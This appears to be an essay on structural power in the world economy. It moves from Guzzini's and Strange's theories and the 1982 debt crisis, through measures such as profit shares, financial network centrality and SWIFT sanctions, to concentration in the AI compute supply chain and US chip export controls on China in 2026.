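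Guzzini objects that this describes power only as it looks to those who have it. He prefers the philosopher Peter Morriss's definition of power as a capacity to bring things about, including things one doesn't foresee or understand. A borrower in Mexico City needed to know what the Federal Reserve could do to him, regardless of its intentions. Under Morriss's definition, the Federal Reserve had power over him before anyone there had thought about Mexico. So even when the effects are unintended, some agent must hold the power, though it may not be aware of having it.

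The sociologist Dennis Wrong proposed a compromise in which a side effect counts as power if the agent foresaw it. In the debt crisis, for example, the Federal Reserve was making short-term dollar loans to Mexico's central bank by the spring of 1982, so it knew that the country was running out of dollars. Under Wrong's rule, the Fed's policy would have become an exercise of power over Mexico around that time, which is awkward because nothing had changed for the Mexicans.

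The same episode also counts against Guzzini's sharp distinction between indirect institutional power and unintended effects. An agent that knows how its policy affects others and keeps the policy has chosen it with those effects included, and a theory of choosing agents can easily explain that choice. Such a theory has real difficulty explaining only unforeseen effects, which are probably fewer than Guzzini implies, at least for a central bank with a large staff of economists.

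### The dollar as a habit

A South Korean company that sells steel to a buyer in Brazil will probably quote the price in dollars, though neither firm uses dollars at home. Each firm trades in dollars because other firms and their banks do. A firm that switched alone would pay more to exchange currencies and would confuse its customers. The Bretton Woods agreement may help explain how the practice spread, but firms kept pricing in dollars after its rules collapsed in the early 1970s.

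This effect is impersonal, and Guzzini finds two versions of the idea in the literature. In one, markets or institutions regularly favour whoever occupies a certain position. Stephen Gill and David Law, for instance, describe how markets favour the owners of capital, who can play one country off against another. With the dollar, the favoured position is being the country that issues the money others want to hold.

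The other version, which Guzzini takes from Richard Ashley, concerns what people take for granted. Ashley borrowed the term "doxa" from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used it for beliefs so settled that people do not recognize them as beliefs or argue about them. For example, a company treasurer may never have wondered which currency to use abroad.

A belief stops being doxa, or taken for granted, once anyone has to defend it. By this standard, the dollar's dominance has already lost some of that status, since China, Russia and India are openly looking for alternatives. Yet most use of the dollar has continued, which suggests that the difficulty of switching sustains it more than unquestioned belief does.

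Guzzini can accept that game theorists explain conventions like this very well. He argues that their explanation includes nobody whose will prevails, so nothing in it counts as power by their own definition. Keith Dowding, who defends the choice-based approach, accepts this and calls the advantage of a favoured position "systematic luck". Guzzini thinks this leaves out the daily conduct that maintains the position, including the conduct of people it disadvantages.

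Strange herself once separated these cases. Haggart and Germain list the four types of international currency she proposed in 1971: top, master, negotiated and neutral. A dominant state imposes a master currency on its dependants, whereas traders choose a top currency because of the issuer's economic position. Her later term, structural power, covers both cases.

### Guzzini's two words

So far, the word "power" has covered a bargaining victory in 1944, a side effect in 1982 and a habit of steel exporters. Guzzini argues that such broad use overloads the concept. If power includes every effect an agent has, it means the same as action. For example, a farmer who sells a load of wheat lowers the price very slightly for all other farmers, but nobody would call him powerful for that. Counting every constraint that people face as power also makes it hard to distinguish from society in general.

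Counting every benefit as power causes a different problem, which critics call the benefit fallacy. Their usual example is the free rider, who gains from an arrangement but remains vulnerable to changes they can't control. Panama is a fair example. It has used the US dollar since 1904 and gains from its stability, but it has no vote on American interest rates.

Morriss tried to include such beneficiaries in the concept of power by saying they have passive power, meaning that they will get a good result whatever they do. Guzzini agrees that analysts should consider them, but he thinks they don't fit a definition of power that began with what agents are able to do.

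To address this, Guzzini separates "power" from "governance". "Power" means agents' capacity to bring about effects, intended or not, so it covers both meta-power and the unintended effects that interested Strange. "Governance" means the effects that come from shared practices rather than any particular agent, such as the dollar prices of Korean steel. Guzzini admits that the labels are a convention, and that the French philosopher Michel Foucault reserved "power" for the impersonal side. A full analysis needs both concepts and has to trace how they connect.

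The debt crisis shows why the connection matters. The Federal Reserve's decision to raise interest rates was an act of power in Guzzini's sense, but it affected Mexico because people around the world habitually borrowed in dollars, a habit the Federal Reserve could not have created by decree. If Norway's central bank had raised its rates to 19% in 1981, it would have had little effect in Latin America, because hardly anyone there had borrowed in kroner.

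The division is clear enough to use, and it helps analysts avoid assuming that every advantage was planned. It is less useful for measurement. Mexico's losses required both the decision and the habit, so there is no obvious way to say how much was due to power and how much to governance. Guzzini leaves the importance of each to be judged case by case.

Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, also warned against using structural power as an explanation in itself. Someone who says the United States won a dispute because of its structural power still has to show how that power led to the win.

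### Who benefits, and who could change it?

Strange could reply without having to find an intention. In *The Retreat of the State* she wrote that one can identify the authority of bodies other than states only by its outcomes, and that it is at work "whenever the choices open to others are changed". In her view a mafia boss mostly uses relational power, while a banker or an insurer mostly uses structural power.

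Taken alone, that sentence is too broad, because it also covers the wheat farmer, who changes other people's choices a little. But Strange always asked who benefits from an arrangement, and her work suggests also asking who could change it. The two questions are more useful together. Panama benefits from the dollar but cannot alter its terms. The United States benefits by borrowing cheaply in its own currency, and its government could also quickly reduce the dollar's role, for instance by restricting foreigners' right to take their money out. It then matters less whether anyone in Washington designed the present arrangement, because keeping an arrangement that one could change is also a decision. According to Guzzini, Strange insisted on unintended effects to show that "agents could make a difference if they wanted".

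If the test is who could change the arrangement, several parties hold structural power, each to a degree that depends on how much it would lose from the change. The United States could wreck the dollar's position more easily than it could rebuild it or hand it to someone else. The dollar would also lose much of its role if China, Japan and the euro area agreed to move their reserves out of it, though they would take heavy losses on the dollars they still held. The United States probably still comes first, but any ranking rests on guesses about the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Guzzini mentions this dependence on counterfactuals as one reason disputes about power are so hard to settle.

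Guzzini later moved part of the way towards Strange on benefits. In 2010 he wrote that inferring power from benefits is a fallacy only if one treats power as a cause. Someone who wants to understand how a system of rule works, rather than who brought about a particular event, has good reason to look at whom the system regularly favours. I would be more cautious for Strange's purposes. Asking who benefits is a good guide to where to look, but it doesn't prove that the beneficiary is in charge.

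### Blame and responsibility

These positions lead to different judgements about Mexico in 1982. If power requires intention, the United States is responsible for the rules it obtained at Bretton Woods, but Mexico's crisis was bad luck, or Mexico's own fault for borrowing so much. Guzzini dislikes this result because calling an effect fate implies that nobody can do anything about it.

Strange would have asked what the United States could have done differently. In a passage reproduced in *Can you guess the source?*, she argued that American scholars who favoured international cooperation might be making it less likely by spreading the myth of lost American power, because the myth encouraged countries to look after only themselves. According to *Structural Power, Power*, a set of summaries of her writings, her remedy was for the other members of the Group of Seven rich countries to jointly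 press Washington to use its power for the general good.

For Guzzini, responsibility depends on whether an effect comes from an agent's power or from governance. An agent that had the power to bring about an effect may be responsible for it, but the capacity alone doesn't settle the matter. To judge the Federal Reserve, one would have to ask what it knew about foreign borrowers, whether a gentler policy would have stopped inflation at home, and whether it could have helped Mexico sooner. Guzzini thinks blaming individuals is misplaced when the effect comes from governance, and the loan officer in Frankfurt has done nothing wrong by writing her contract in dollars.

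Somebody may still have a duty to act. In *Nobody to Shoot*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) disagree about how power relates to structure, but both separate blame from political responsibility. People who contributed to an outcome can share political responsibility for it without being at fault. Those politically responsible for the debt crisis would include the bankers who lent at floating rates, the officials who borrowed, and the people who set American policy. This is compatible with Guzzini's view, since he holds that even impersonal governance works only through what people do. Lenders and borrowers could, for example, arrange more loans in the borrower's own currency, so that a decision about American inflation would no longer change what Mexico has to pay.

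## Can structural power in the world economy be measured?

In 1988 Milner and Snyder showed that Strange had misread a table she used to argue that American hegemony had survived. She thought the table, from *Business Week*, showed the American share of world output in various industries, and she treated the small changes between 1970 and 1985 as evidence of lasting dominance. But the table's three main headings, "manufacturing", "services" and "all others", added up to 100% in every column. It showed how the American economy divided among industries, and it would have looked the same if that economy had shrunk by half relative to the rest of the world.

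Strange had also written that American service industries would hold at least half of the world market. The book she cited put the American share of world "invisible" trade, which covers services and investment income, at 19.7% in 1978 and falling.

Milner and Snyder concluded that Strange "may be right or wrong" and asked her to publish the data. She wanted to count the output of American-owned firms wherever they operated, and the nearest figure they could find gave her some support. Robert Reich, an American writer on economic policy, had stated that American multinationals accounted for over 17% of world exports in 1966 and about the same share two decades later, with more of those exports coming from their foreign plants. But Milner and Snyder couldn't trace his source, and his figures measured exports rather than output.

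Susan Strange's reply, which reused the title *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony*, cited a *Financial Times* report on the biotechnology company Genentech and an unpublished paper on American competitiveness. According to the entry under that title in an online bibliography of her work, her main answer was that adequate evidence could exist in theory but would be too difficult to collect. That answer is weak, given that she had told her colleagues they were counting the wrong things.

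More data would not have settled the dispute, because Strange never said what result would have counted against her. This is why Norrlöf complained about imprecise benchmarks. Strange called the United States dominant in finance without saying whether dominance meant half of the world's credit, a clear lead over the next country, or something else.

Norrlöf, whom Haggart and Germain quote, also called Strange's sorting of currencies "theoretically questionable and empirically impractical". In South Korea, for example, the dollar is a "top" currency for exporters, but it might also be a "master" currency because the country relies on American troops. Statistics on how many dollars Koreans use cannot distinguish these roles.

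Even the number of things to measure is disputed. In a 2012 chapter summarised in *Structural Power, Power*, Andrej Pustovitovskij and Jan-Frederik Kremer object that Strange assumed a fixed set of dominant structures without proving that they exist. They would start instead from the goods that states need and can offer.

### Counting profits and owners

Starrs (2013), in *American Economic Power Hasn’t Declined—It Globalized!*, came close to collecting the data that Strange had thought too difficult to gather. He agreed with her that national statistics mislead when firms produce across borders, and used Apple's products as an example. Because China exported virtually all iPhones and iPads, trade figures made China look like the leader in the field. But Hon Hai, the company that assembled them there, was Taiwanese, and its total profit in 2011 was $2.6 billion, while Apple, which owned the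 design and the brand, made $33 billion.

Starrs therefore sorted the companies in the *Forbes* lists of the world's 2,000 largest for 2006 and 2012 into 25 industries and calculated what share of each industry's profits went to firms from each country. (Schwartz's profit shares come from later editions of the same lists.) In 2012 American firms had the largest share in 18 of the 25 industries, with 74% in computer hardware and software and 84% in healthcare equipment and services. Chinese firms took 4% of the profits in electronics, although China had been the largest electronics exporter since 2004.

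He also used 40% as a benchmark for dominance, because that is the lowest common estimate of the US share of world output just after the Second World War, when most scholars agree the United States dominated the world economy. By that standard, American firms dominated 12 industries in 2012. Japanese firms dominated one, and no other country's firms dominated any.

Starrs admits that such a benchmark is "somewhat arbitrary", and the choice affects how much decline appears. By a count from his table, American firms passed the 40% mark in 13 industries in 2006 and 12 in 2012, hardly a change. With a 50% mark, the number falls from nine to seven. American firms came first in 22 of the 24 industries with figures for 2006, but in 18 in 2012. That drop is awkward for a paper whose title denies any decline. In *The Chimera of Global Convergence*, Starrs found that they still led 18 industries in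 2013, so the fall had at least paused.

He has explanations for the losses. In banking, for example, the American share of profits fell from 34% to 15% while the Chinese share rose from 2% to 24%. He points out that Chinese banks earned most of this at home, under rules that limited what they had to pay depositors, and so didn't take it from Western banks. That is fair, but many American retailers and healthcare companies also earn most of their money at home. If domestic profits are weak evidence of Chinese power abroad, then the domestic profits of American companies should be discounted too.

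Starrs then looked at who owned the companies. American firms held 46% of the publicly listed shares of the world's top 500 corporations in 2012, although only a third of those corporations were based in the United States and the country produced 22% of world output. Americans were also the largest national group of shareholders in the top twenty European companies. Chinese firms made up 5.8% of the top 500 and Chinese owners held 5.9% of the shares, which suggests they owned almost nothing outside China.

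Ownership figures also don't show who benefits from a company's profits or who controls it. A fund manager in New York may hold shares for savers in Toronto, and a thousand small shareholders may have no say in how a company runs. Quartz's *What's good for American corporations isn't necessarily good for Americans* objects that corporate profits need not benefit the population. Milner and Snyder had already questioned whether American multinationals answer to Washington. Starrs still held the same thesis twelve years later, when Holbrook and McLaren (2025) interviewed him about it in *US Economic Decline Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*.

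His figures are the best available answer to Strange's question about who benefits, but they are much weaker evidence of who could change the arrangement. A Swiss drug company and an American one can earn the same profit under the same patent rules, even if only one of their governments could have got those rules adopted.

### A network of five countries

Another group of researchers measures countries' positions in a network rather than what they own. In a simple example, residents of five countries, A to E, need to pay one another. Banks in B, C, D and E hold foreign accounts only with banks in A, so a payment from B to C has to go through A. In a map of this network, each country is a node and each banking link is a tie.

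Centrality scores measure how important a node's position is. Degree centrality counts a node's ties. A has four, the maximum, and every other country has one. Betweenness centrality counts how often a node lies on the route between two others. B, C, D and E form six pairs, and the route between each pair runs through A.

Suppose that B and C get tired of this and open accounts with each other, and that later everyone else does the same.

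| Network | A's ties | B's ties | Pairs that must pay through A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays through A | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| B and C open a direct link | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| Every pair has a direct link | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

A has four ties in every row, but in the last row it no longer stands between any two others. A study of who can block payments therefore needs to measure betweenness, because a count of ties could miss this change.

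A central position is good evidence of structural power because it makes it hard for others to leave. In the first network, A's banks can double their fees or demand more paperwork, and the others must accept this or build new links. How much power this gives A depends on facts the map doesn't show, such as how quickly the others could build those links and whether A's government has legal authority over A's banks. If B and C could link up within a week, A has little power even with a perfect score.

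Conversely, suppose E writes the accounting rules that banks in all five countries follow. E then has structural power in Strange's sense, even though it still has only one tie and the lowest possible centrality.

### The United States in the banking network

*The Political Economy of Global Finance* (Oatley, Winecoff and colleagues, 2013) maps real countries in this way. Its first source is data from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, on what banks in one country hold in another. The data cover 24 countries, and the paper compares the first quarters of 2000, 2005, 2008 and 2010. It scores each country by how many others held bank assets there and how large the holdings were. The United States came first and Britain second, far ahead of the rest, and the United States became more central over the decade.

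Their second source was an International Monetary Fund survey that covered 68 countries' holdings of foreign shares and bonds in 2009. They drew a link wherever a country had placed more than 7.5% of its foreign portfolio in another. The resulting network had the same shape, with the United States in the middle. Argentina, for instance, had put more than 80% of its foreign portfolio there.

This hierarchical shape affects how crises spread. Oatley and colleagues compare it to air traffic, where a thunderstorm over a hub like Atlanta delays flights across the country, but the same storm over Wilmington, North Carolina, delays few people elsewhere. A banking crisis in a peripheral country usually stays local, but the American banking crisis contributed to others in more than twenty European countries. Such effects follow from the pattern of ties, whatever the US government intends. They are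 the unintended effects that interested Guzzini, and centrality seems to capture this side of structural power well.

The structure of the same network may also help explain why the American position lasts. A country first attracts foreign money because it has sound institutions and active markets, which Oatley and colleagues call fitness. It then attracts more because investors want to trade where others already do, so that they can easily find a buyer. Network scientists call this preferential attachment. Winecoff (2016), in *Why Is the U.S. Still So Important in the Post-Crisis Global Financial System?*, compares it to his own use of Microsoft Office, which he was using because he knew his editors could open the file. He reports that the United States became more prominent in the global banking network, on two measures, after the 2008 crisis, even though the crisis had started there.

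Winecoff presents his work as an update of Strange, who, he says, admitted she had never developed a method. He returned to the project in *"The persistent myth of lost hegemony," revisited* (2020), which links structural power to the science of complex networks.

It is difficult to infer a country's power from its position in a network. Oatley and colleagues take from network theory the idea that central actors have more influence, but their maps do not test it. Britain came second in the banking data, yet in 2008 its central bank needed dollars from the Federal Reserve, which was never going to need pounds from the Bank of England. The maps record where people keep their money. An Argentine may buy American bonds because she distrusts her own government, and her purchase is little evidence of who wrote the rules of the bond market.

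Oatley and colleagues warn that the network can change suddenly, like an earthquake. Pressure on the hub builds as rivals improve their own markets, but the network holds its shape for a time because people keep going where others go. If they are right, centrality can stay high until shortly before the hub loses its position, so it is a poor early sign of decline.

### How a hub becomes a weapon

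In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a government can turn a central position into power over others. Much of the world's money, information and trade runs through a few hubs, most of which private firms built for convenience. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can observe every cell. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

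To use a network hub on its territory to gather information or exclude other countries, a state also needs legal authority over the firms that run the hub and domestic institutions able to give the relevant orders. American agencies could oblige large American internet companies to hand over information, but in 2019 Farrell and Newman found no American institutions with which Washington could demand that another country be cut off from the internet. In financial messaging, the United States could do both, provided that its allies agreed.

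Their main financial example is SWIFT, a cooperative of banks based in Belgium. SWIFT carries the standard messages with which banks instruct one another to pay, but it does not move the money itself. It handles almost 30 million messages a day, according to a talk by Newman summarised in NSI's *Weaponized Interdependence*. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded records from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia to trace terrorists' money, an example of the panopticon effect.

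The chokepoint effect came in March 2012, when the European Union prohibited messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list and SWIFT disconnected them. The United States and its European allies wanted Iran to limit its nuclear programme, and members of Congress had been threatening SWIFT itself with sanctions. The disconnected banks could still send instructions by telephone or through banks that were not on the list, but this was slow and costly, and most foreign banks were unwilling to take part.

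Newman credits the exclusion with leading Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal. It probably helped, but its separate effect is hard to measure. The European Union banned imports of Iranian oil in the same year as the exclusion, and American penalties deterred banks from financing oil sales elsewhere, so any fall in Iran's trade reflects all three measures.

Iranian banks returned to SWIFT in 2016. In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal and restored sanctions, many of them aimed at foreign firms, even those with no presence in the United States. European governments objected, and the French finance minister said that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", but SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks that November. The United States therefore had more power than Farrell and Newman's condition that allies must agree would suggest. SWIFT apparently suspended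 the banks because it feared American penalties, whereas in 2012 the allies had agreed to cut them off.

In Strange's terms, disconnecting a bank to change Iran's policy is relational power. It works because of a structure in which a bank can barely trade abroad without SWIFT. But the United States did not design SWIFT for this purpose. Drezner (2026) notes in *Network and Structural Power* that Washington was often unaware that such networks could serve as weapons, because private firms had created them. A state can therefore control a chokepoint without having set the rules that made it one.

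### Building ways round

The Iranian case gave other rule-takers a reason to look for alternatives. Farrell and Newman's companion article, *Introducing a New Paper on ‘Weaponized Interdependence’* (2019), describes a proposal for Europe to create financial channels outside American control, investigate European companies that obeyed Washington too readily, and retaliate against American ones. France, Germany and Britain had already founded a small clearing company, INSTEX, so that firms could trade with Iran without sending money across the border. It completed only one transaction, for medical goods in 2020, before its owners closed it in 2023. Legal permission to trade with Iran was of little use to companies that had much more to lose in the American market.

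Larger countries have done better at building their own systems. Russia began building a messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians talked of disconnecting it from SWIFT. When the European Union cut off seven Russian banks from SWIFT in 2022, they could still use the Russian system to exchange messages inside Russia. China opened its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in 2015 for payments in its own currency.

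Drezner's paper, which the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2026, is the most recent broad assessment of these efforts. He concludes that the United States still has more network power than any other country and that the move away from the dollar remains marginal. CIPS has 194 direct participants, against more than 11,500 member institutions for SWIFT. These figures overstate the gap, because many other banks use CIPS through a direct participant. The two systems can also work together, so growth in CIPS does not always mean a loss for SWIFT.

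Drezner offers no overall score, and he thinks it impossible to judge in the short term whether a rival network will survive. His evidence about how America uses its power is more telling. He argues that Washington now coerces other countries more often without succeeding more often, though the study he cites dates from 2019. One reason is that Washington demands more. In 2018 the Trump administration made twelve demands of Iran, eight of them unrelated to nuclear weapons. According to Drezner, the memorandum the two sides reached in June 2026 fell short even of the 2015 deal. America's position in the payment network had changed little in between, so its centrality could not have predicted the result.

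Russia's gas pipelines are the clearest case of a position that gave less power than expected. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American, European and Russian officials all believed that control of the pipelines gave Moscow structural power over Europe, and a map of the gas trade would have supported that belief. But Russia and Europe depended on each other, and Europe found substitutes sooner. After the invasion, European countries bought gas elsewhere, although this was expensive. Russia could not send its gas to China without new pipelines, which Drezner expects to take at least a decade.

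China's position in rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, has so far held up better. China has a near-monopoly on processing them, and profit margins are so thin that private firms elsewhere have little reason to compete. Drezner credits this dominance with making Trump reverse course in the trade war of 2025. He also thinks China acquired it mostly by accident, through policies meant to create jobs.

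These cases differ in how much each side would lose if the other left and how soon it could find a substitute. A measure of structural power should include both, along with profits and positions. For Russian gas, researchers could have estimated part of the loss before 2022 from the capacity of ports and other pipelines. For the dollar or SWIFT, the loss from leaving depends on how many others leave at the same time, which nobody knows in advance.

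Sanctions records are also an inadequate measure of structural power, because they omit the cases in which it worked best. Drezner argues that the real value of network power is latent, in that others avoid defying the United States because they know what it could do. A list of successful sanctions would not include a German machinery maker that decides against opening an office in Tehran because it fears losing its American bank.

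## Who controls the computing power that AI depends on, firms or states?

AI developers train and run their models on compute, which means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the cloud services that rent them out. A few suppliers dominate most stages of producing compute. As with Russian gas, their power depends on how much customers would lose without them and how long it would take to find a substitute.

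Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares concentration across the stages of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, with data up to July 2026. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

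Akimitsu gives no replacement times for these suppliers. The times in the table are rough estimates from past cases.

| Stage | Leading supplier and share | Time to replace it | Governments that can block sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography for the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | Ten years or more | Netherlands, United States |
| Fabrication of those chips | TSMC, about 90% | About five years for a new plant | Taiwan, United States |
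| AI accelerators | Nvidia, about 86% | Months to several years, depending on the buyer | United States, and China for its own imports |
| Cloud services | Amazon, just under 30% | Months to years | United States |

### From lithography to the cloud

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light. Production of the most advanced chips relies on extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. ASML decides which chipmakers get new machines first, and its engineers keep the installed ones running. It delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, but mass production with EUV began only in 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for producing one.

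The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips that these machines print, and when its plants are full, it decides whose chips to make first. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication at 92% and dates the figure to 2025, but he cites a 2021 report. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, puts TSMC's share at more than 90%, citing a 2022 book. TSMC clearly leads, but its current share is less certain than these figures suggest. The company announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, using an older process than its best one in Taiwan. A newcomer would have to build a plant and also learn what TSMC already knew. Samsung and Intel own EUV machines too, so a customer could switch to one of them, though it would first have to redesign its chip.

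TSMC also does about 90% of the advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Three firms make the memory, and the largest, SK Hynix of South Korea, has about 57% of the market. Akimitsu's index of 4,174 for this market matches shares of 57%, 22% and 21%.

The finished product is an accelerator, a chip built for the calculations that AI models need. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them and chooses which buyers to supply when demand exceeds output. Akimitsu puts Nvidia's share at 86%, but the figure has a weak basis because he attributes it to the 2021 report in one place and to unnamed analysts in another. Ereli gives 88%, from a 2024 report. The share also depends on whether one counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

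Nvidia's software makes it harder for customers to switch to another company's chips. Programmers have written AI code for its CUDA system since 2007, and moving that code means rewriting and testing parts of it. Google has used its own accelerators since 2015 and trains its main models on them, but a small firm without Google's engineers would find this much harder.

Most developers rent AI chips from a cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63% of the world's cloud revenue in 2025, yet the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration for the whole market is only 1,410. Both figures cover every kind of cloud service, because nobody publishes good figures for AI computing alone. The cloud companies set prices, ration scarce chips among customers and can close accounts. A small developer could probably move to another provider within months, but the US Air Force, which runs its satellite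 control system on Amazon's cloud, would need much longer. Building new capacity is also slow, since a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steadily from AI models and cloud services back towards raw materials. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is at the far end, with an index of about 9,800 because China produces 99% of it. But he counts firms at one end of the chain and countries at the other. All three big cloud companies are American, so counting by country, as he does for gallium, would give the cloud an index of at least 63², or 3,969. His own index for frontier AI models is about 500 by developer and over 5,000 by country. A company in Ohio can choose between Amazon and Microsoft if one of them treats it badly, but that choice is little help to the Brazilian government if its worry is the US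 government.

His argument about prices is more convincing. When an input's price rises, the product's cost rises by that percentage times the input's share of the cost, so if gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would add only 0.1%. The danger is that the supply stops altogether. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, then suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, which contains gallium, but recover almost none of it. They could add equipment to extract it without opening a mine.

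### The American export rules

ASML, TSMC and Nvidia could each refuse to supply a customer, but governments have imposed the most important refusals. In 2020 TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei, one of its largest customers, after the United States extended its export rules to cover chips made for Huawei in foreign factories with American tools. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China, partly because of American pressure.

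The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls and still blocks sales of Nvidia's best chips. In January 2026, it stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of the H200, an older model, and began to judge them case by case. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips at the time. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the US government collects a 25% tariff as they pass through the country.

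Until recently, Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought American accelerators and sold computing time to customers in China, an arrangement that appeared to be legal.

A new rule closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H200 chips running at full power. By comparison, leading developers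 train on clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), their owners need an American licence to start renting them to Chinese companies above the limit. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain one. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that qualifies for an exemption. BIS also withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that it had never enforced.

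It is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority to control rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover such services, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority. BIS now claims that its existing rules have covered the practice since 2023. Its announcement (BIS, 2026) attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split within the US government.

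### What China bought

American permission turned out to be only half of what a sale required. By May 2026 the United States had approved 272,000 older chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to licensing data reported by Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. In the same month Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that about ten Chinese companies could each buy up to 75,000 H200s, but that none had received any. (The two accounts don't quite fit, since the licensing data give Tencent 150,000. Its total may include chips from Nvidia's rival AMD.)

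The Chinese government had told companies to hold back from buying Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted them to buy Chinese ones. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* adds that the government feared hidden vulnerabilities in the H200s, because every one had to pass through the United States on its way to China.

Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. According to Financial Express, around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to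 China despite US approval*.

Washington, Beijing and Nvidia could each stop the sale of Nvidia's accelerators to China. Nvidia has most of the world market for accelerators and had lobbied for years to sell in China, but it still needed approval from both governments, which never fully agreed.

### Did the controls hold Chinese developers back?

When the controls tightened, Chinese developers lost their main supplier, Nvidia, which had held about 95% of the Chinese market for advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his problem, not money.

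Smuggling and renting made up for part of the loss. The investment bank Jefferies, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), forecast that the new rule on rented computing might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress expects no drop in revenue, because other buyers are waiting for the same chips. But if Jefferies is roughly right about the size of the business, Chinese companies had been getting several times as much American computing power through foreign data centres as through licensed purchases, which were worth less than $10 billion a year.

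Another way to judge the controls is to compare Chinese and American models. In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It also estimated in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and when the best one is, the estimate implies that China's best model is at most about four months behind. The Chinese lag could be longer when the best open model is American.

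Neither figure measures what the controls achieved. The seven-month average begins after the first controls, so there is no earlier period to compare it with, and nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy any chip they liked. Chinese firms may also have trained their models on rented American chips or on text produced by American models. A small gap would then be evidence that firms got around the controls, not that chips are unimportant.

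Developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, which a gap in test scores doesn't measure. Akimitsu reports that in July 2026, Chinese models accounted for about 66% of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese organisations also released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Epoch AI's data for 2025, against 68 from American ones. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and a count of releases treats weak and strong models equally. Still, these numbers suggest that the controls have not kept China far from the frontier. The controls seem more likely to have made Chinese AI more expensive and limited its scale. They also gave Beijing a reason to build up its own chipmakers, much as sanctions led Russia to build its own payment messaging system.

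### Has authority passed to firms?

In *The Retreat of the State*, Strange argued that states were losing authority over their economies. New technology was becoming more expensive and going out of date faster, so firms had to sell to the whole world to recover their costs, and governments competed to attract them. She thought that power had moved sideways, from states to markets and firms, and upwards, from weak states to stronger ones whose reach extended beyond their borders. She also thought that some power had evaporated, in that nobody was exercising it any more.

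*Between retreat and return* (Bosoer, 2026) revisits Strange's book thirty years later. Bosoer agrees that technology firms have acquired structural power, especially in cloud computing, where three companies influence the conditions under which everyone else develops AI. Strange had written about firms keeping unofficial embassies in Brussels and Washington, but in 2017 a state, Denmark, appointed an ambassador to the technology industry. Still, Bosoer sees no clear sign that states are retreating, mainly because governments around the world now demand "digital sovereignty", meaning control over the digital systems they depend on.

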